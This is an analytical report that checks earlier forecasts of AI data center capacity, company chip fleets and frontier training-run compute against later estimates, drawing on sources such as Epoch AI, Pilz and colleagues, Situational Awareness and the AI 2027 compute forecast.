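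By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. Abilene was next by compute, with 1.02 million H100e, followed by New Carlisle with 818,000, Prometheus with 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta with 769,000.

Ranking data centers by power can give a different order than ranking them by compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, put New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW at Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 had 36% more compute, because its newer Nvidia chips deliver more per megawatt than New Carlisle's.

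Some recent entries may be earlier projections rather than new observations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatically generated changelog, records that Abilene passed a million H100e on 1 November and that Anthropic's Lake Mariner site expanded on 31 October. The data from around June already listed both dates as projections. The database may have switched these expansions to "operational" when the projected dates arrived, so the entries are weaker evidence than an image or a company filing.

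Other sites missed their projected dates. Epoch AI had projected about 820,000 H100e at New Carlisle for 21 June, but the changelog records the increase on 19 October, four months later. Epoch AI had also projected a million H100e at Prometheus for 1 October, but the site was still 23% short at the end of November.

### Forecasts from construction plans

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025) predicted the month in which each of five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power. The table compares those predictions with later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power using a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, 1.4 for SpaceXAI and Abilene, and both values for Meta and Microsoft.

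| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.1 GW in March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 0.7 GW in April, 1.3 GW in mid-June | 2–4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW at the end of November | at least 8 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW at the end of November | at least 6 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 1.2 GW on 1 November | 4 |

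All five forecasts were too early, with a median delay of about four months. Epoch had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case. Part of its shortfall, and part of Prometheus's, may come from revised estimates of the sites' sizes rather than from slow construction.

The size forecast for Colossus 2 was much better. In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that the site would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, about 5% below the November estimate. Plans and permits are a good guide to a site's size because the company has already ordered the buildings and power equipment. They are a less reliable guide to its opening date because any late component can delay it.

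Dates further ahead have slipped too. Epoch expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026 and recorded it in mid-April, but it has moved its expected completion date from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

### Forecasts from power limits and trends

In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. It based this range on Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a 5 GW campus, and the view of the head of NextEra, a large utility, that sites for 1 GW existed but one for 5 GW would be hard to find. New Carlisle reached the bottom of the range almost four years before 2030, but the top is still untested.

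Epoch AI also calculated how much power a training run would need in 2030 if compute kept growing on trend. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 MW, including cooling, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow about 200 times (5,000 ÷ 24), to roughly 6 GW. This was more than Epoch AI expected one campus to have.

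Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used a trend instead. They collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and looked at those that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, split about equally between more chips and faster chips, and power doubled annually. Starting from Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, they extrapolated the size of the leading system:

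| June of | H100e | Total power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

These H100e figures use 16-bit speed, but that choice makes little difference for the chips at the largest sites. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had 2.2 times the predicted compute and about 2.2 times the predicted power. A site with a million H100e appeared a year earlier than predicted.

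Rounding accounts for some of the error. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 200,000 H100e gives about 630,000 by June 2026, which would still have been too low by a factor of 1.8. The rest comes from growth faster than the trend Pilz and colleagues fitted to six years of data, which included slow-growing government systems. Companies' systems alone had grown 2.7-fold a year, and the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold since August 2024.

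Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also extended a trend in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* cites a rumour of a 1 GW cluster with 1.4 million H100 equivalents being built in Kuwait, as an example of a leading cluster around 2026. Colossus 2, in Memphis, reached that compute on time, but with 1.2 GW of IT power and roughly 1.7 GW in total.

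The later clusters Aschenbrenner predicted look much less likely. He projected that cluster power would grow tenfold every two years, reaching 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The largest site planned for 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 3 GW in total.

The same plan makes the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for 2030 look less extreme. Power would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to go from 3 GW in mid-2028 to 9 GW in mid-2030, which is slower than the past trend. Pilz and colleagues doubted that a company could get 9 GW at one location, because that equals the output of nine nuclear reactors, and expected developers to spread training over several sites.

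### Forecasts from chip roadmaps and site reports

In 2025, a reader commenting on *AI 2027* used Nvidia's release schedule and the construction plans for Abilene to predict that the site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and about 1 GW of power in 2026. By Epoch's November count, it had about 403,000 chips, if the 1 November expansion took place as recorded.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis, which follows construction closely, called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). By Epoch's estimates, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first, but trackers disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, notes that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle only fourth.

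SemiAnalysis also expected Colossus 2 to overtake Meta and Anthropic in compute capacity by the third quarter of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. If SemiAnalysis meant each company's largest site, Colossus 2 came close in October, with 278,000 H100e to New Carlisle's 300,000. Amazon then expanded New Carlisle, and Colossus 2 didn't pass it until June 2026, more than eight months late. The forecast was much further off if SemiAnalysis meant all the compute those companies used, because Anthropic alone had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

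The table collects the forecasts in this section that have a size and a date.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Later estimate ÷ forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | trend | 1.4 million H100e around 2026 | 1.05 | on time |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | power | campuses of 1–5 GW by 2030 | not due | low end almost 4 years early |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | trend | 500,000 H100e in June 2026 | 2.2 | 3 months early |
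| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | trend | 1 million H100e in June 2027 | not due | 12 months early |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | trend | 9 GW in June 2030 | not due | — |
| Comment on *AI 2027*, 2025 | chip roadmap and plans | 400,000–500,000 chips at Abilene in 2026 | 0.9 | on time |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | construction | Colossus 2 passes Meta's and Anthropic's largest sites by the third quarter of 2025 | 0.9 | 8 months late |
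| Epoch AI, 2025 | power and permits | 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.05 | on time |

A forecast's measured error depends on the day of the check, because capacity arrives in large blocks. On 1 June 2026, the largest site had 760,000 H100e, and the forecast by Pilz and colleagues was too low by a factor of 1.5. Two weeks later, it was too low by a factor of 2.2. If capacity grew smoothly, the ratio could be converted directly into a delay. With a doubling every seven months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of 2.2 would be about eight months behind.

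None of these forecasts started from world chip supply. The comment on Abilene came closest, but it used the date new chips would be available rather than the number factories would make. Pilz and colleagues used supply only as a check, and found that the 2 million chips in their 2030 system would take between 1% and 27% of that year's production. Chip supply therefore sets only a loose limit on the size of one site. Plans and permits are better evidence for a forecast one or two years ahead, with about four months added to the expected opening date.

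### Why a site is bigger than a run

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, typically less than 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. A listed data center may therefore contain several clusters. A training run can also span more than one data center, as some of Google's have.

Large sites often have several users. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft share the Fairwater sites. The terms of these deals are often secret, so outsiders may know who uses a site but not how much of it each user has.

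Mixing chip types reduces the compute a single run can use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the site at 276,000 H100e, which matches SemiAnalysis's count of about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s. A run on the older chips alone would have 200,000 H100e, 28% less. If the developer used every chip but gave each the same amount of work, the GB200s would sit idle while the slower chips finished, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100e.

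Sites also serve users and run experiments, and some equipment is always idle or under maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60% to 80% of capacity.

Pilz and colleagues compared the speed that the largest training runs needed with the speed of the largest company-owned system at the time. They estimated the needed speed by dividing each run's training compute by its duration and assuming 40% utilization. From 2019 to 2025, the system was consistently about ten times as fast as the run needed. The systems grew 3.0-fold a year and the runs 3.4-fold, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

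The ratio compares the largest system with the largest run, even when they belonged to different companies. It also uses each system's speed at its fastest precision. If that speed is for 8-bit arithmetic but the developer trained at 16 bits, the run needed a fifth of the chips rather than a tenth. At a tenth to a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, the largest run would use roughly 150,000 to 300,000 H100e. A forecaster who assumed that one run would fill the site would therefore overestimate the run's size by a factor of five to ten.

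## Predicted fleets and training runs checked against estimates

Satellite photos of data centers can't show a developer's whole fleet or the model it is training. Anyone checking a forecast of a fleet or training run therefore has to compare it with a later estimate, and some estimates of training runs rely on the same assumptions as the forecasts.

Dean's April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027* is good to check because it gives a number for nearly every step from the world's chips to the finished training run. The AI models in it are fictional, as is their developer, a leading company based on OpenAI.

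| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Developer share | Run share | Chips in the run (H100e) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 648,000 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 2e28 |
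| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | +1e28 |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | +1e28 |

Each chip count is the product of the three columns before it. The plus signs presumably mark compute added to an existing model, since Dean expected developers to spend 2027 post-training the large 2026 model instead of pre-training a new one.

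Agent-1 is the most useful row, because its training period began after the forecast came out and has now ended. Eight months is 2.1e7 seconds, and Dean's compute budget assumes 30% utilization of the 16-bit peak:

18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e

648,000 × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 2.1e7 seconds ≈ 4e27 FLOP

The same method roughly reproduces the other rows, except that it gives 1.5e27 FLOP for Agent-0 instead of 1e27. The 40% utilization that Dean uses elsewhere would raise the Agent-1 figure to 5.4e27 FLOP.

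### The stock was too high and the share too low

Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million. That is a good result for a supply forecast, but Dean's starting stock was too high and his growth rate too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate that it tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million. He expected it to grow only 2.1-fold that year.

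Only 12 to 16 million H100e were operating by then, so the 18 million in the Agent-1 row was too high for a training run by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The 18 million was also a year-end figure, but the run's midpoint was the end of October. Dean's growth rate gives about 16 million for that date.

The developer share was wrong in the other direction. Dean gave the leading company 9% of the world's compute, while OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the compute in operation. Multiplying his figure for the global stock by 9% gives 1.62 million H100e, which is 7% below Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI and within its 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

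For the training run, the fleet at its midpoint matters more. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily through 2025, the company had about 1.36 million H100e at the end of October, so the forecast was 1.2 times this estimate. The difference is smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

The next table compares more of the forecast with estimates for OpenAI. The average fleets are calculated on the assumption that growth is steady within each year and, for 2026, that the fleet grows 3- to 4.5-fold.

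| Quantity | Dean's forecast | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 386,000 |
| Average fleet in 2025 | 1 million H100e | about 900,000 |
| Fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.62 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| Compute spending in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion, reported |
| Average fleet in 2026 | 4 million H100e | 3.2–4.1 million, projected |
| Compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $50 billion, planned |

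The spending forecasts are ranges because Dean gives different figures in two of his tables. He seems to have underestimated spending more than he did chips. According to Epoch AI, even Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, and $40 billion is the top of Dean's range for the leading developer.

This was a real test, because OpenAI disclosed its 2025 power capacity after the forecast came out, but not a very hard one, because the forecast looked only eight or nine months ahead. Extending OpenAI's 2024 growth rate for another year would have given 1.45 million H100e at the end of 2025, 17% too low. However, a forecaster in April 2025 would have had to guess the starting fleet.

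### Company fleets in two sets of projections

OpenAI's fleet might have been a lucky hit, so it's worth checking other companies too. Dean projected how much compute each large buyer would add in 2025 from its announced spending. Meta, for example, had announced $65 billion. He assumed that 54% would go to AI servers, at $22,000 per H100e:

$65 billion × 54% ÷ $22,000 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

In late 2024, one analyst compiled a tally from different evidence. The analyst started from Meta's statement that it would have 600,000 H100e by the end of that year, estimated other fleets from Nvidia's revenue, and added reported orders of Blackwell chips for 2025, counting each chip as 2.2 H100e. The table shows the fleet sizes that both sets of inputs imply for the end of 2025. The tally's figures for Google and Meta are slightly low because they leave out Hopper chips bought during 2025.

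| Company | Late-2024 tally | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.2–3.7 million H100e | 4.0 million | about 5 million |
| Meta | about 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | 0.5–1.0 million | 1.5 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Epoch AI's figures for Google and Meta include chips that weren't yet running. With a one-quarter delay, Google had around 4 million in operation, which matches Dean's projection.

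Dean's bad miss was xAI, where the estimate was more than twice too high because it took the company's announcement of about $30 billion of server spending at face value. The tally discounted Elon Musk's claim that xAI would have 300,000 Blackwell chips running by the summer of 2025, and allowed for 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year. That was still too many, as SpaceX's later disclosures point to roughly 140,000. But the tally also counted only 100,000 of xAI's 200,000 older chips, so the total was about right.

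Dean's company projections are also hard to reconcile with his world total. The additions for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI sum to 9.7 million H100e, or 88% of the 11 million that he expected the industry to make in 2025. That would leave 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, all of China and everyone else. Forecasts built from corporate announcements tend to have this problem because every company plans as if it will get the chips it wants.

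The tally's total was also inaccurate. It put Nvidia's expected 2025 sales at 2 million Hopper and 5 million Blackwell chips, or about 13 million H100e, but Epoch AI's figures imply that all chipmakers together sold about that much.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

Estimates of individual training runs are much less certain than estimates of fleets. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch AI's training compute data and lists the ways Epoch AI gets each figure.

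| Method | Evidence used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | the developer's own figure | few frontier developers publish one |
| Operation counting | parameters and training data | closed models disclose neither |
| Hardware | chips, time and utilization | someone usually has to assume the utilization |
| Cost | training budget | needs a chip price as well as a utilization |
| Benchmarks | test scores of similar models | better algorithms look like more compute |

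In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers operation counting to the hardware method when it has enough information for both, because operation counting doesn't require guessing utilization. To estimate compute from benchmarks, analysts fit a curve of test score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if its uncertainty is a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" for a factor of 10, and "Speculative" for a factor of about 30. Our World in Data's example of a confident estimate is one for a developer that discloses training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. That run would take 3.5e25 FLOP at 30% utilization and 5.8e25 at 50%, so typical uncertainty about utilization is well within the factor of 3. If the chip count comes from a leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast instead, the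 estimate is labeled only "Likely".

Many frontier models don't even have a leaked chip count. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Sonnet resembled GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that it probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train. Opus 4 was larger, so Epoch AI estimated that it probably took 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, and recorded 1.5e26 with the label "Speculative".

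Developers occasionally rule out a figure for a model's training compute. In a statement relayed by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model. Such a statement can be more useful than an elaborate estimate because it doesn't depend on assumptions about chips or prices.

Checking a supply forecast against an estimate made with the hardware method is partly circular, because both multiply chips, time and an assumed utilization. If both assume 40% utilization and the developer achieved 20%, the forecast and the estimate can agree while both are twice the true value.

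Such a comparison can still test the number of chips and the length of the run if those come from separate evidence. Testing the whole chain requires a developer's own figure or a count of operations, as with Llama 3.1 405B. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are also circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of studies of how compute affects benchmark scores.

### The Grok 4 estimate

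The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. It based this figure on what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and it calls the company's public statements "often vague".

Dividing the FLOP by the chip time gives the speed that the two figures imply:

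5e26 ÷ (246e6 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 565e12 FLOP/s per chip

That is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak, which is above the typical 30% to 50%, or 29% of its 8-bit peak. So either xAI did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, or the FLOP figure is too high for the number of hours. At 30% to 50% of the 16-bit peak, the same hours would give 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning could lower the total further. If it took half the hours and ran at a third of the speed of pre-training, and pre-training ran at 40% utilization, Grok 4 would have used about 2.3e26 FLOP. The 5e26 figure could still be right, but the total depends heavily on utilization and precision, which xAI hasn't disclosed.

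The other published figures for Grok 4 depend on the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, so they don't check it independently. Epoch AI uses those hours to calculate a cost of $490 million in two ways, from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. The estimate of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity uses them too. The size of the site is a looser but more independent check. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s, which could have delivered the hours in 51 days, so the estimate is at least physically possible.

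The Agent-1 forecast is 8 times the Grok 4 estimate in FLOP but 15 times in chip-hours (3.8 billion against 246 million). The two ratios differ because Dean uses a utilization of 30%, while the Grok 4 estimate implies 57%. Chip-hours are the better basis for comparison here because they leave utilization out.

Grok 4 came out in the month when the Agent-1 run was supposed to start, so it isn't evidence for or against that prediction. It is a fairer comparison for Agent-0, which Dean expected to reach 1e27 FLOP by May 2025. That was twice the estimate for Grok 4 and roughly four times the estimate for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Unless a developer kept a larger model to itself, the Agent-0 prediction was too high, even though most of the training period had already passed when Dean published it.

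### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Testing the Agent-1 row requires an estimate for a model trained between mid-2025 and early 2026, or soon after. No published estimate for such a model seems to exceed Grok 4's. Epoch AI still called Grok 4 the largest known run in a September 2026 summary. This is weak evidence that no larger run exists, because the same summary listed New Carlisle as the largest data center three months after Colossus 2 had passed it.

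The best new evidence is a chip count for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a similar number and identified the chips as Grace Blackwells. The number probably refers to GPUs rather than server racks, as the article's text calls them, because 100,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million GPUs, several times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

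At about 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 Grace Blackwells amount to about 250,000 H100e. The training compute also depends on how long and how efficiently they ran.

| Utilization (16-bit peak) | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| 13%, as in Beam's pre-training | 2.5e26 FLOP | 5e26 |
| 25% | 5e26 | 1e27 |
| 40% | 8e26 | 1.6e27 |

In *GPT 6*, a page on the model, a commentator guesses that pre-training lasted from about January to July 2026. If so, the right-hand column is more realistic, and Astra probably matched or exceeded Grok 4. On these numbers, it had a roughly even chance of passing 1e27 FLOP.

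Brockman's remark also limits OpenAI's earlier runs, none of which can have used more than 100,000 GPUs. Even with the best chips OpenAI then had, that is about 250,000 H100e, while the run in Dean's row for Agent-1 needs 648,000. Reaching 4e27 FLOP in eight months with 250,000 H100e would take about 77% of their peak 16-bit throughput, and no published large run has come near that. At 8-bit precision it would take about 38% of the peak, more than twice the share DeepSeek achieved. OpenAI therefore almost certainly didn't complete a run like Agent-1 on schedule.

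The last link has been neither confirmed nor refuted for the industry as a whole, because Google had enough chips for such a run but has not published the training compute of its recent models.

Astra also gives a rough new value for the run share. If OpenAI's fleet kept growing fourfold a year, it rose from 1.7 million H100e in January 2026 to about 3.5 million in July. A run on 250,000 H100e would have used 14% of the fleet in January and 7% in July. The true share is somewhat higher, because Brockman said "more than" 100,000, but it would have to be several times higher to reach the 36% Dean assumed for a run in this period.

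Replacing Dean's inputs for Agent-1 one at a time shows which ones account for the difference. The second column uses OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of October 2025 and, for the other inputs, values in line with training runs that developers have disclosed or outsiders have estimated.

| Term | Dean | Alternative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fleet | 1.62 million H100e | 1.36 million | 1.2 times |
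| Run share | 40% | 13% | 3.1 times |
| Utilization | 30% | 25% | 1.2 times |
| Duration | 8 months | 3 months | 2.7 times |
| Training compute | 4e27 FLOP | 3.4e26 | 12 times |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from the run share and the duration, which the developer chooses. The alternative is also an estimate, made with the same method but assuming that the run resembles past ones, and it happens to be close to the size of Grok 4.

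### The question of a 1e27 FLOP model

A public forecasting question could settle part of this. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. It opened on 17 September 2025, when Grok 4 held the record, and takes separate forecasts for US and non-US developers.

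If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have passed 1e27 FLOP around December 2025. Nothing in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026 would have resolved the question as "Yes", but the question stays open until June 2027. Hardware is not the obstacle, since OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for its next models, according to PC Gamer. If they are Grace Blackwells and run at 25% utilization, they would reach 1e27 FLOP in about seven weeks.

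Under the rules, the outcome depends as much on disclosure as on training. A developer's own statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate, whose confidence label doesn't matter. A "Speculative" estimate of 1e27 would count as a "Yes" even though its 90% range extends down to about 3e25. A real 2e27 run might not count if its developer didn't disclose the compute used and outside analysts underestimated it. The developer must also publish the model by 31 May 2027, so a run still in progress then won't count.

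It is also unclear what the total includes. Our World in Data describes Epoch AI's training compute field as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but Epoch AI's own guide says it records fine-tuning in a separate column. For a model with 7e26 FLOP of pre-training and 4e26 of reinforcement learning, the answer could depend on whether the reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative will void the question if it emerges that a model published before 17 September 2025 had already used 1e27 FLOP. This would happen if a real counterpart to Agent-0, the model in *AI 2027*, had come out on the forecast's schedule and its developer disclosed the compute.
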